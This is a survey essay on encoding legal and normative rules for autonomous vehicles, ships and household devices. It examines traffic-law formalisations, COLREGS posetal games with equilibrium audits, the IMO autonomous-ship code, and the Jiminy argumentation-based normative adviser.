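In 2015, Rizaldi and Althoff made the assumptions in the first row, so their formula would allow a gap of one metre at motorway speed. They acknowledged that real drivers need time to react but left reaction time out to keep the formalisation simple. *SanDRA* assumes that the leading vehicle can brake harder. The exactness of each formula comes from the engineer rather than the law.

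Bhuiyan and colleagues faced the same choice. To decide whether a car can overtake safely, their system checks whether the car has a safe distance and can safely change lanes. They took both tests from earlier engineering research, including the checker by Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff. Their logic handles "unless it is safe" as an exception, but the definition of "safe" comes from outside the logic, and a verifier function would have to import it in the same way.

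Other terms cannot be reduced to distances and times. The Highway Code requires drivers to be considerate, and RoTRA passes this on to the car as a required action. Collenette and colleagues don't define "considerate", but they suggest that following the "should" rules may often substitute for a definition. In their right-turn scenario, the car that ignored those rules turned in front of oncoming traffic. In their view, it would have failed a driving test for inconsiderate and unsafe driving, although it had obeyed every specific "must".

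### Encodings and laws since 2025

Many recent encodings use temporal logic, which can express requirements such as stopping before a junction when the light is red. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) points out that these logics can also measure the margin by which a vehicle complies. This would be useful in a culture, where a verifier returns True whether a car exceeds the safe distance by ten metres or ten centimetres.

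*MakSafe* (2026) criticises many earlier checkers for testing only separate moments and for not modelling the space that vehicles continuously occupy. The first criticism could also be made of the Queensland system, because a car at 30 m/s travels 1.5 m between its samples. Rizaldi and Althoff had already used continuous motion and occupied areas in 2015. Other researchers are trying to automate the encoding. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), for example, converts traffic rules into Prolog.

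Sartor and Wyner's *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) is the recent work closest to the idea of a shared culture. They want people and vehicles to use the same version of the Highway Code, so they write its junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program converts into Prolog. They also allow for justified violations, such as passing a red light to make room for an ambulance. A camera reports the violation, the vehicle submits its reasons and its view of the situation, and a "validator" with the same rules decides whether to impose a penalty.

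In Sartor and Wyner's sample code, a vehicle is exempt from stopping at a stop sign if it has any justification, and being in a hurry counts as one. The vehicle uses such exemptions only if it sees nobody it might hit and has enough penalty points left. The first condition offers little protection at a junction where a wall hides the crossing traffic, and the second lets the vehicle break the rule whenever it has points to spare. They present the system as a proof of concept and have not yet reported measurements from their simulations. In a culture, their exemption would be an argument that attacks every duty and whose verifier depends only on what the speaker wants, so the validator's later review would be the only safeguard.

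Legislators have begun to make someone answerable when no human is driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally. The Act counts a vehicle as travelling legally if the risk of its committing a traffic infraction is "acceptably low", which is an open-textured term. From July 2026, AB 1777, a Californian law passed in 2024, allows police to issue notices of non-compliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

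## Collision rules at sea: pairwise duties among many vessels

Ships almost everywhere follow the 1972 Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS), which applies to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing ships can navigate. Most of its steering rules give one vessel priority over another for a stated reason, which suits a culture well. Some of its terms are as vague as those of traffic law, but the harder problem is that the rules assign duties between two vessels, and a ship in a busy strait may meet several at once.

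### Giving way and standing on

The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* contains the full text of the rules. Rules 13 to 15 cover three kinds of encounter between power-driven vessels that can see each other and risk colliding. An overtaking vessel keeps clear of the one it overtakes. Vessels meeting head-on both turn to starboard (right). When two vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side keeps clear and avoids passing ahead of it.

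A vessel that must keep clear is a *give-way vessel*, and Rule 16 requires it to take early and substantial action. The other is the *stand-on vessel*, which must keep its course and speed under Rule 17. Standing on is therefore a duty, whereas winning a dispute in a culture only confers a right. A driver who has right of way at a junction may wave the other car through, but a stand-on vessel that turns to let the other vessel pass breaks Rule 17 and may turn into the path that the other vessel has chosen to avoid it.

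The stand-on vessel may manoeuvre despite its duty to stand on once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not acting properly, and must manoeuvre once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. Rule 2(b) more broadly requires mariners to consider all dangers and special circumstances "which may make a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger". Like the Dutch ban on endangering traffic, it puts avoiding collisions above the other rules, but it doesn't specify which of two conflicting duties a vessel should drop.

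### Three vessels and two duties

Suppose vessel V₁ is overtaking vessel V₀ while V₂ is crossing from V₀'s starboard side. V₀ must hold its course for V₁ and turn to starboard for V₂, but it cannot do both. Rule 17 covers only the case "where one of two vessels is to keep out of the way", and *Staying on Spec* (2026), a paper on monitoring vessels in real time, notes that the rules always specify encounters for two vessels. Rule 2(b) may not help yet, because V₂ may still be too far away to pose an immediate danger. If V₀ waits until the danger is immediate, it breaks its duty to act early.

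The dialogues of Raymond and colleagues also involve only two vessels at a time. Suppose the motion is "I may hold my course". V₁ opens against V₀, which replies "you are overtaking me" and wins. V₀ then opens against V₂, which replies "you have me on your starboard side" and wins. Each dialogue ends correctly, and the combined result is sensible, since V₀ turns and V₁ keeps clear of it. In the speedboat simulation, 16 boats settled their encounters this way. But neither dialogue accounts for V₀ breaking its duty to V₁ to hold its course. If V₁ has decided to pass on the starboard side, V₀ will turn across its bow.

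An encoder who tries to avoid this by putting all three claims into one argumentation framework can get the wrong result. Let H₀, H₁ and H₂ be the claims of the three vessels to hold their course, and suppose that V₁ and V₂ are no danger to each other. H₂ attacks H₀, and H₀ attacks H₁. The grounded extension is {H₂, H₁}, so V₁ may hold its course because H₂ defeats H₀, the only claim that attacks H₁. But under Rule 13, V₁ is the overtaking vessel and must keep clear of V₀ until it is finally past, even if V₀ has to give way to V₂.

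The framework does better when each of three vessels has the next one on its starboard side. The three claims then attack each other in a cycle, so no non-empty set of them is admissible. All three vessels must give way, which in practice means turning to starboard.

A dialogue between two vessels can at least mention a third, because a verifier function takes both the player and the context as inputs. When V₁ complains that V₀ should have held its course, V₀ could reply "I had to turn for V₂", which gives V₁ a reason it can understand. However, letting this reply attack the complaint ranks giving way above standing on, which the COLREGS do not do. The dialogue also does not settle how far V₀ should turn, which may determine whether any of the three vessels collide.

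### Ranking concerns instead of exchanging arguments

Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, propose a method without dialogue. A regulator ranks general legal concerns once, in what they call a guideline, and may leave some of them unranked. Their guideline for the COLREGS puts avoiding collisions above giving way and standing on, and does not rank the last two against each other. ("Posetal" comes from "poset", short for partially ordered set.)

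This order then applies to each encounter. A ship receives three scores, or metrics, for every other vessel nearby: one for collision, one for giving way and one for standing on. In an encounter of three vessels, each ship therefore has six scores. A score is zero if the ship complies and negative if it does not, with lower scores for worse violations. The collision score, for example, depends on the relative speed of the two vessels while they are within collision distance. Scores for the same concern are not ranked against each other, so the law does not favour hitting one ship over hitting another.

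The other two scores build on earlier translations of the COLREGS into temporal logic. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses a version in which the give-way vessel must manoeuvre within a time t_m and resolve the risk of collision within 2t_m. An engineer therefore chooses a number to represent "early", as with "safe distance" on the road.

Given the scores and their order, Lercher and colleagues define when one course of action is at least as good as another. Action γ′ is at least as good as γ if

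for every metric m with m(γ) > m(γ′), there is a more important metric m′ with m′(γ′) > m′(γ).

In other words, wherever γ′ does worse, it must do better on something that ranks higher. If each action is at least as good as the other, they have equal scores throughout. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are incomparable.

In their example, two robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Above all, they must avoid a collision. They must also keep enough clearance from each other and stay inside a marked area, and neither of these two rules ranks above the other. The right-hand robot's path is fixed, and the left-hand robot has four options. The numbers below are illustrative.

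| Path of the left robot | Collision | Clearance | Marked area |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: squeeze past | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| b: drive straight on | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| c: squeeze past by another path | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| d: leave the area | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Path d does worse than b on the marked area but better on collision, which ranks higher, so d is better than b. Paths a and c are also better than b, and equal to each other. Neither a nor d is better than the other, because a does better on the marked area, d does better on clearance, and neither criterion ranks above the other. The robot may therefore choose a, c or d.

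A planner that added up the scores would treat a and d as tied, and would switch to d if the robot had to go only half as far outside the area. Under the partial order, a and d stay incomparable whatever the size of the violations. Lercher and colleagues see this as an advantage over weighted sums, where changing one weight can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

### Why adding priorities cannot legalise anything

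With several vessels, the best trajectory for each depends on what the others do. The method searches for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of trajectories in which no vessel could do strictly better by changing only its own. Lercher and colleagues call a combination legal if it is an equilibrium when every vessel considers only its legal scores.

Ship operators also care about arriving on time and saving fuel, and may have views on matters that the law leaves open. They may refine the legal order by ranking two unranked metrics, merging two unranked metrics into a single score, or adding private goals below all the legal ones. None of these changes reverses a strict preference in the law.

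Refinement can therefore remove equilibria but never add any. If a combination is not an equilibrium, some vessel has a strictly better alternative. That alternative is still strictly better after the refinement, so the combination is still not an equilibrium. In the corridor example, suppose the robot's owner ranks the marked area above clearance. Paths a and c now beat d, which drops out, while b remains as bad as before.

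Three power-driven vessels in a ring, which the paper calls the triangle, show the effect on a larger scale. The triangle has 102 legal equilibria. Adding private goals of reaching the destination by a short, quick route leaves 17. When one vessel, Bravo, also ranks giving way above standing on, 11 remain, and when another, Charlie, adopts the opposite ranking, 6 remain. The theorem does not guarantee that any equilibrium remains, so some combinations of operators' preferences could in principle eliminate them all.

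Regulators can refine the guideline in the same way. Rule 18 requires a power-driven vessel to keep clear of a sailing vessel, and both to keep clear of a vessel engaged in fishing. Lercher and colleagues extended this by requiring ships to meet their duties to the highest-ranking vessel first. In a triangle with one fishing vessel, the change cut the legal equilibria from 92 to 50. The 42 removed were those in which a power-driven vessel failed to give way to the fishing vessel. If a regulator adds a priority that contradicts the existing ones, the order contains a cycle that shows which priorities conflict.

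The guarantee covers only changes that make the law more specific. A regulator who reverses a priority, as the town did when it moved fire engines ahead of ambulances, may make illegal behaviour legal. Reversing a priority in a culture is as easy as any other change, but the encoder gets no guarantee there, whether the change reverses a priority or makes the law more specific.

### Seven encounters and thirteen broken duties

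Lercher and colleagues simulated seven encounters between ships 175 or 305 metres long, most of them travelling at 5 m/s. Before each encounter began, every ship committed to one trajectory from a fixed list that included turns to either side and changes of speed. In the triangle encounter, each of the three ships had 41 trajectories, which makes 68,921 combinations. A program checked every combination and kept the equilibria. It then chose the equilibrium with the least severe collisions overall, breaking ties by the least severe violations of the other duties.

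No ships collided. The chosen equilibria involved the following violations:

| Encounter | Vessels | Duties to stand on broken | Duties to give way broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing, one vessel fishing | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Triangle, one vessel fishing | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Crossing and overtaking | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Four vessels of mixed classes | 4 | 3 | 2 |
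| "Gauntlet" of four vessels | 4 | 1 | 1 |

An audit then compared each violation with every trajectory the ship could have taken while the others kept to theirs. A violation is *unsatisfiable* if no available trajectory would have complied with the rule. It is *forced* if compliance was possible, but every trajectory that improved the score for that rule would have worsened another score that ranks above it or has no ranking relative to it. All 13 violations were forced. In the triangle, for example, all three ships turned to starboard. Each had two trajectories that would have met its duty to stand on, but both would have worsened its score for giving way.

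The definitions guarantee most of this result. If a ship could improve its score on a broken rule by worsening only lower-ranked scores, that alternative would be strictly better, and the original combination would not be an equilibrium. The audit therefore confirms that the software works and gives a reason for each violation, but it is weak evidence that the ships behaved well. The absence of collisions and unsatisfiable violations is more informative, because the simulations could have produced either.

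"Forced" is also a generous label when the law leaves many duties unranked. If a ship has a duty to hold its course for one vessel and a duty to turn for another, the guideline excuses it whichever it does. In the encounter with vessels of mixed classes, one power-driven ship failed to give way to a fishing vessel, and the audit counts this as forced too.

It is unclear why, in the crossing and overtaking case, two ships each broke a duty to stand on for the other, since Rule 13 makes only the overtaken vessel stand on. The formulas may reassign the roles as the ships turn. If so, they depart from Rule 13(d), under which a change of bearing does not release an overtaking vessel from its duty.

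An auditor can use the same legal scores to detect a *defector*, a vessel that puts its own goals above the law. Lercher and colleagues ran four cases in which one ship headed straight for its destination at full speed while the others responded legally. The auditor checks whether each ship's trajectory was a best response on legal grounds alone. This doesn't require knowing anyone's private goals, but it does require a list of what the ship could have done, which would be different for a ship with a damaged rudder.

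The test identified the defector in three of the four cases, although the abstract reports all four. The exception was Bravo in the crossing and overtaking encounter. It had to stand on for both other ships, so it broke no rule by going straight, whatever its motives. Lercher and colleagues acknowledge a harder version of this problem, in which a ship picks a legal trajectory that pushes the others towards an equilibrium it prefers.

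### From a simulation to the sea

These were one-shot games, in which nobody could change course after seeing what the others did. A ship at sea would have to solve the game repeatedly, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of vessels. The audit also depends on the list of trajectories, since a longer list might contain a way to comply that the shorter one lacked. Lercher and colleagues name both problems as future work. Their rules apply only in good visibility.

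Continuous replanning already works for two vessels. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports that a planner updating ten times a second handled ten head-on and ten crossing encounters without collisions or rule violations. In one crossing, the stand-on vessel had not started to move, so the give-way vessel planned to go straight ahead. Two seconds later, the stand-on vessel had picked up speed, and the give-way vessel turned to starboard. In a one-shot game, the give-way vessel would have needed to predict that the other vessel would start moving. The experiment does not show how the planner would handle conflicting duties, which cannot arise in the same way between two vessels.

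### Games and dialogues compared

In the privacy-aware culture of Raymond and colleagues, agents hide facts that determine who should win, so the wrong boat can win. Vessels in the game hide only goals that rank below the law. The facts that decide priority at sea are mostly visible, because they consist of positions and courses, and the COLREGS require special classes of vessel to show lights and shapes. The game therefore protects privacy with little loss of legal compliance partly because its problem is easier.

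Ships can coordinate without revealing their goals by using a protocol called belief play. Each ship lists the equilibria it would expect given its own goals and assuming the others have only legal motives. It broadcasts the list, and all the ships keep the combinations of trajectories that appear on every list. Lercher and colleagues prove that these are exactly the true equilibria, provided no ship attributes to another a priority that the other does not have. In each remaining combination, every ship has confirmed that its own trajectory is best for it.

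The lists still let others see which legal equilibria a ship has left out. A ship could also leave out true equilibria it dislikes, vetoing them without lying, much as an agent in a dialogue can win by withholding a true argument. The proof assumes that every ship follows the protocol. In the triangle, belief play took 159 messages. A simpler protocol, in which the ships pass round one proposal and each replaces its own trajectory with its best reply, took about 11. It requires no knowledge of the other ships, but it may reach a worse equilibrium, and nobody has proved that it always reaches one under the COLREGS.

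In a culture, leaving rules unranked can let whoever speaks first win. The game accepts unranked rules and returns several legal outcomes, so something must then choose among them. Lercher and colleagues assume that the law provides a score for this choice. The COLREGS contain none, so the researchers wrote one that scales violations of the duties to give way and to stand on, then adds them up. Their formula therefore settles a trade-off that the regulator left open, and under a different formula, a different ship could be the one to break its duty.

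The game gives an investigator more information than a culture does. The transcripts of V₀'s two dialogues would show that V₀ won against V₁ and lost to V₂. An investigator could check both verdicts and still not know whether V₀ had a trajectory that satisfied everyone. The investigator could learn this from the audit, at least for the trajectories on the list. However, checking a transcript requires only the culture and a few facts, while repeating the audit requires the scores of every alternative.

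A dialogue serves a sailor on V₁ better. "I had to turn for the ship on my starboard side" is short, cites a rule that every officer knows and can come while there is still time to act. The statement that no vessel could have improved its position alone is accurate but of little use on a bridge. The audit could support a good contrastive explanation, since it identifies both the broken duty and the duty that prevented compliance. Lercher and colleagues did not test such explanations on people. Their protocols also leave no role for a skipper who steers by eye and cannot broadcast equilibria, although Raymond and colleagues designed the culture for participants like that.

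### The 2026 code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships in May 2026. The code covers cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, but is not mandatory, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). Lercher and colleagues write that the code requires autonomous vessels to comply with the COLREGS, but IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* states that they "should" comply. The binding duty comes from the COLREGS themselves, which apply to all vessels.

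Under the code, an autonomous ship has no privilege over a conventional one. Its navigation system should be able to avoid collisions as the COLREGS require, and its actions should not create another situation with an intolerable risk. The second provision matters when a ship meets several others, but the code's navigation chapter does not rank the ship's duties to them. A human master remains responsible in every mode of operation and should have the means to intervene, even from shore.

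Under the code, software should also be transparent and explainable in all its decision-making, and auditors should be able to trace it to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. Investigators should be able to restore a complete record of the ship's operations from its data, including automated decisions where applicable, and operators should keep the data for at least 30 days. The code does not prescribe a form for the explanations. To meet these provisions, a culture could provide its transcripts and the facts behind each verifier's answer, and a posetal game could provide the trajectories evaluated and their scores. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version of the code by July 2030, to enter into force in January 2032.

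## The Jiminy adviser: when family, maker and law disagree

Raymond and colleagues assume that every agent accepts one culture, just as the COLREGS bind all ships. A machine in a home instead gets its norms from the family that lives with it, the company that built it and the law of the country, and these norms can conflict. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) propose an adviser that turns the norms of all these stakeholders into arguments and works out a recommendation. They named it after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience.

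Each stakeholder has an "avatar" inside the machine, a program that holds that stakeholder's norms, because manufacturers and legislatures can't send a representative to every house. The avatars build their arguments from what the machine perceives, as Alcaraz describes, so the design could also supervise an agent that learns.

### Marijuana in a teenager's room

The main example in 2019 is a family home with internal cameras and air-quality sensors. One day the house detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or also call the police. The stakeholders have supplied eight norms, most of them with a single value attached, and one "standpoint", which comes from the child:

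| | Source | Norm or standpoint | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | Parents | A child who smokes marijuana is behaving badly | Health |
| n2 | Parents | If a child behaves badly, the house should alert the parents | Responsibility |
| n3 | Parents | If a child behaves badly and the house has alerted the parents, it should not alert the police | Autonomy |
| a1 | Child | If the marijuana is for a medical purpose, n7 does not apply | – |
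| n4 | Manufacturer | We should do good to our consumers | Good to consumers |
| n5 | Manufacturer | We should obey the law | Legality |
| n6 | Manufacturer | If we want to do good to consumers, we should not report them to the police unless the law requires it | Privacy |
| n7 | Law | A minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally | Health, legality |
| n8 | Law | If someone behaves illegally, the house should alert the police | Legality |

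Norms n1 and n7 are constitutive: they turn a camera's observation into "bad" or "illegal" behaviour. From the table and the sensor data, the adviser builds five arguments:

- A (parents): the child is behaving badly, so the house should alert the parents and therefore not the police.
- B (law): the child is behaving illegally, so the house should alert the police.
- C (manufacturer): we should do good to our consumers, so the house should not alert the police.
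- D (child): the marijuana is medicinal, so smoking it does not count as illegal.
- E (observation): the child is smoking for recreation.

These arguments attack one another in three ways. A and B *rebut* each other, as do B and C, because their conclusions conflict. D *undercuts* B by attacking the step from smoking to illegality. E *undermines* D by attacking its premise that the marijuana is medicinal.

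Nothing attacks E, so E is acceptable and D is rejected. B conflicts with A and C, and each side attacks the other. The grounded extension contains only E, so the house gets no advice about the police. The two preferred extensions are {B, E}, which supports calling the police, and {A, C, E}, which opposes it.

If the marijuana were medicinal, the adviser could not build E. D would defeat B, and {A, C, D} would be the only preferred extension. But D depends on the child's reading of the drug law, and nothing in the graph checks whether the law exempts medicinal use.

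The graph also loses the duty to alert the parents, which nobody disputes. Calling the police is compatible with alerting the parents, and B conflicts only with the last step of A. But A is a single node, so accepting {B, E} means rejecting all of it, including that duty. Liao and colleagues mention that they leave some of the smaller arguments inside A to E implicit.

### Choosing an extension by its values

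To choose between the two extensions, Liao and colleagues compare the values behind them. They assume that the values rank, from most to least important, as legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. The norms used in {B, E} carry the values V₁ = {legality, health}, and those used in {A, C, E} carry V₂ = {responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health}.

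An order on single values does not yet rank sets of values. Two principles, which they take from earlier work by Modgil and Prakken, do this in different ways. For any sets V and W:

- *Democratic*: V is at least as good as W if, for every value w in W, some value v in V satisfies v ≥ w.
- *Elitist*: V is at least as good as W if there is some value w in W such that every value v in V satisfies v ≥ w.

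Under the democratic principle, V₁ is at least as good as V₂ because legality ranks above everything in V₂. The reverse is false because nothing in V₂ ranks as high as legality, so the house calls the police. Under the elitist principle, V₁ is at least as good as V₂ because both its values rank at least as high as health, which is in V₂. But health is also in V₁, so V₂ is at least as good as V₁ for the same reason. The two sets tie, and the house still has no answer.

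When all the values are ranked in a single order, as here, the democratic principle compares the highest value on each side, and the elitist principle compares the lowest. The number of stakeholders or values on each side doesn't matter, so under the "democratic" principle the law outweighs the parents and the manufacturer together because it has the top value.

A stakeholder could exploit this by choosing which values to attach to its norms. If the parents removed "health" from n1, the lowest value in V₂ would be "good to consumers", which ranks above "health", and the elitist principle would select {A, C, E}. If they instead added "legality" to n2, arguing that parents are legally responsible for their children, the democratic principle would give a tie. Neither change affects what any norm requires of the house.

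Value-based argumentation, as Bench-Capon and others developed it, usually applies values earlier, to the attacks. An attack fails if the audience ranks the value behind the attacked argument above the value behind the attacking argument. Parents who put autonomy first and a judge who puts legality first can then draw different conclusions from the same graph, and it is clear whose ranking produced each conclusion. Liao and colleagues keep all the attacks and use one order for the whole house, so somebody has to choose that order.

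Liao and colleagues suggest that users could set the order in a system that is not critical, such as a smart home, and expect certification authorities to supply values and priorities when a product comes to market. The result can depend on who decides. Under the democratic principle, parents who put autonomy at the top would get {A, C, E}, while an authority that put legality there would get {B, E}. Liao and colleagues call choosing the order an open challenge that may need a further layer of argument. They also worry that a user who submits norms last, already knowing those of the manufacturer and the law, could write norms to beat them.

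### Three steps in the 2023 version

In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) no longer use values and instead rank arguments by kind. Observed facts override conclusions about what counts as what, and both override obligations. Permissions also override obligations, because they express exceptions. Arguments for obligations start out equal, whichever stakeholders they come from.

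A *moral dilemma* arises when the extensions under comparison contain conflicting obligations. The adviser first looks for dilemmas among the stakeholders' separate graphs. If it finds one, it can take up to three steps to resolve the dilemma. At any level without a dilemma, it can recommend every obligation that appears in at least one extension.

Their running example is a smart speaker whose recordings reveal a threat to many lives. The manufacturer is registered in Norway. The stakeholders' norms lead to these arguments:

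- The law requires the manufacturer's devices to comply with the law (*law*). It also requires companies that do business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation.
- The household wants a device that collects data to protect its users' privacy (*privacy*), and one that discovers a grave threat to report it (*report*).
- The manufacturer wants a device that discovers such a threat to collect data without permission (*collect*). It also holds that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

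In the household's own graph, *privacy* attacks *report*, so the household accepts only *privacy*. The law accepts *law* and the manufacturer accepts *collect*, and each of these three obligations conflicts with the other two.

The first step puts all the arguments into one graph and adds the attacks between stakeholders. *Law* and *privacy* attack each other, as do *collect* and *privacy*. *Collect* also attacks *law*. The graph has two preferred extensions, one with *collect* and *report* and the other with *privacy*.

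Neither extension contains *law*, because all the stakeholders share a list of conflicts in which *collect* counts against *law* but not the reverse. If *law* also counted against *collect*, *law* and *report* would form a third extension. Whoever writes the list therefore influences which options survive, although the list belongs to no stakeholder.

The second step merges the norms themselves, so that an argument can use norms from several stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm about registration now combines with the law's norm about the GDPR to produce a new argument, *gdpr*, which requires the speaker to comply with that regulation. *Gdpr* and *collect* attack each other, and the number of preferred extensions rises to three, so sharing knowledge makes the disagreement worse in this case.

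Combining norms or knowledge can also end a disagreement. In a variant of the example, the law has no GDPR norm and permits companies that do business in Norway not to protect privacy. Combined with the norm about registration, this permission defeats both *privacy* and *collect*, and leaves one extension, in which the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat. *Thirteen Challenges in Formal and Computational Argumentation*, by Yu, van der Torre and Markovich, gives another case, based on the film *I, Robot*. A robot can save either the detective Spooner or a girl from a river, but not both. Spooner wants it to save the girl because she has longer to live, but the robot knows that she has incurable cancer. If Spooner and the robot pool their knowledge, they may agree to save Spooner.

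In the third step, the adviser ranks the stakeholders using its own rules. For the speaker, the law has priority over the manufacturer if the device collects data. The law also has priority over the household if the device finds a threat, but the household has priority over the law if there is no threat. In the example, these rules remove the attacks of *privacy* and *collect* on *law* and the attack of *collect* on *gdpr*, and add an attack of *law* on *collect*, which leaves only one extension.

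| Stage | Change to the graph | Obligations in each preferred extension | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate graphs | – | law / privacy / collect | 3 |
| 1. Compare arguments | Adds attacks between stakeholders | collect, report / privacy | 2 |
| 2. Combine norms | Adds *gdpr* and its attacks | law, report, gdpr / collect, report / gdpr, privacy | 5 |
| 3. Rank stakeholders | Removes three attacks and adds one | law, report, gdpr | 0 |

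The speaker reports the threat, complies with the law and the GDPR, and neither protects the household's privacy nor collects data without permission.

### What the theorems guarantee

Liao and colleagues prove that the facts and obligations in any single extension are consistent with each other, and that no extension accepts an argument while rejecting a part of it. They also prove that the first step keeps every earlier attack, and that the second keeps every earlier argument and attack. New attacks can still remove a dilemma or bring one back, so keeping the earlier ones doesn't guarantee progress towards resolving dilemmas.

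The third step is circular, because the priorities depend on which arguments are accepted, and vice versa. The adviser therefore takes a candidate set of arguments, revises the attacks according to the priorities in the set, and checks whether the set is still an extension. It also checks that the claims behind the priorities hold without relying on those priorities. Suppose the law has priority over the family only in dangerous situations, and the family has an argument that defeats the law's claim that the situation is dangerous. Without the second check, the law's claim could prevail because of the priority, even though the priority depends on that claim. A further theorem shows that the adviser can simplify the calculation by working out the priorities and the arguments behind them first, then adding the obligations.

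No theorem shows that the three steps will resolve a given dilemma. The article's final proposition states only that, at each level, a dilemma either exists or does not. Liao and colleagues leave the conditions under which each level resolves all dilemmas to future work.

If a conflict remains after the third step, Liao and colleagues suggest letting the machine choose freely or passing on the obligations from a largest group of extensions that do not conflict. In an extended abstract of the article, they add that designers can set a default for such cases, because designers know in advance which situations are sensitive.

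### The smart home under the new rules

The 2023 article does not return to the teenager, but its definitions would change the case. An argument for an obligation may now start only from facts and from conclusions about what counts as what. One obligation cannot trigger another, because a duty to do something doesn't mean anyone has done it. Argument A breaks this rule by moving from "the house should alert the parents" to "the house has alerted the parents", which n3 requires as a fact. The manufacturer's argument C has a similar gap, and n6 makes an exception for reports that the law requires, so the manufacturer can be left aside here.

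When the house first detects the marijuana, the family's norms therefore support only alerting the parents, and the law's norms support alerting the police. These two obligations don't conflict, so the adviser recommends both calls without taking any of the three steps. If the house alerts the parents first and then consults the adviser, n3 applies and creates a dilemma. The first step leaves the two sides' arguments attacking each other, and the second adds nothing, because none of the family's norms combine with the law's. The outcome then depends on a priority rule, so whether the police hear about the teenager may depend on when the house asks for advice.

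The wording of n3 matters too. Suppose the parents write it as a permission, so that the house *may* refrain from calling the police once they know. Under the definitions, permissions override obligations regardless of who grants them, so the family's permission defeats the law's obligation as soon as the first step joins the graphs. A priority rule favouring the law would not help, because such rules only re-rank arguments of the same kind, such as two obligations.

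Liao and colleagues cite the principle that a lower authority cannot prohibit what a higher one permits. Their definitions also let a family exempt itself from the law. An encoder could prevent this by letting a permission override an obligation only if the permission comes from the same stakeholder or one with priority.

With the permission in place, the recommendation also depends on where the adviser stops. Before the first step, the only obligations are to alert the parents and to alert the police, so there is no dilemma, and an adviser that stops there calls the police. An adviser that continues to the first step alerts only the parents. Liao and colleagues allow either policy. For sensitive applications, stakeholders might agree to stop at the first level without a dilemma, so that the adviser ranks stakeholders only when a dilemma requires it. However, they generally expect higher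 levels to give better recommendations. For a self-driving car, they suggest moving up the levels until a deadline and using the latest result.

### An agreement or a ranking?

The smart speaker acquires a duty that no stakeholder accepted in its own graph. The household has a norm about reporting threats, but its privacy norm defeats the reporting norm. Neither of the law's norms mentions reporting. In the third step, *law* defeats *privacy*, which leaves *report* without an effective attacker, so the speaker informs the authorities. If the household had never written the reporting norm, the recommendation would not include a report.

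Liao and colleagues call a recommendation "agreed" if it is unopposed within the extension that contains it. The speaker's recommendation meets that test because a priority rule removed the household's objection, though the household was never persuaded. "Agreed" better describes the outcome of the first two steps, at least when one stakeholder contributes a fact or norm that defeats another's argument on grounds the other would accept. In the *I, Robot* case, for example, Spooner's reason for saving the girl no longer holds once he knows about her illness.

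Liao and colleagues answer the charge that the adviser imposes a ranking partly by saying that it has no fixed one. They reject majority rule, as well as always putting the law above the manufacturer or users above regulators. The adviser ranks stakeholders only in a given context and after the other steps have failed. They compare this to private international law, which decides which country's law governs a cross-border inheritance without ranking the countries overall. But they note that each country has its own rules for such cases, whereas the adviser has a single set for everyone.

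They do not say who should write that set. The priority rules depend on the domain, and the article takes them as given. The problem of 2019 therefore remains, although it is smaller and easier to see. A rule such as "the law has priority over the household if the device finds a threat" is easier to debate in public than a ranking of six abstract values. It also gives stakeholders less room to gain by relabelling a norm, apart from the loophole for permissions.

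Designers who knew every sensitive situation in advance could settle each one before selling the device and would not need an adviser. In the extended abstract, Liao and colleagues reply that stakeholders can change during the life of a device. Keeping each stakeholder's norms separate lets designers add or remove a stakeholder and trace which one supported a decision. Liao and colleagues also concede that, beyond the obvious engineering problems, the shortcomings of any method for resolving moral conflicts are currently hard to evaluate. The 2019 and 2023 papers work through examples and report no trials with real households.

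The journal article also considers an "off" switch that would let users stop the adviser from constraining the machine. Parents with such a switch could settle the marijuana case in their own favour, whatever priority the law had.

Explanations have to include the ranking as well. In 2019, Liao and colleagues justified the call to the police partly by saying that A and C fail because B, which attacks them, is accepted. The same reasoning would support {A, C, E}, where B fails because A and C are accepted. Parents who want to know why the house called the police learn more from hearing that someone ranked legality above autonomy. The 2019 explanation does mention that the choice was based on values, and the 2023 one names the priority rules that removed the attacks on *law*, but neither includes who made the ranking or where the parents could contest it.

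### Letting the avatars argue

Some of the same researchers, Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, have since criticised the design in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning* for giving stakeholders no control over how the adviser will use their norms. The household, for example, could not control how the adviser used its norm about reporting. They call the 2023 design the Autonomous Jiminy and propose a Dialogue Jiminy, in which the avatars choose their own moves and try to persuade one another.

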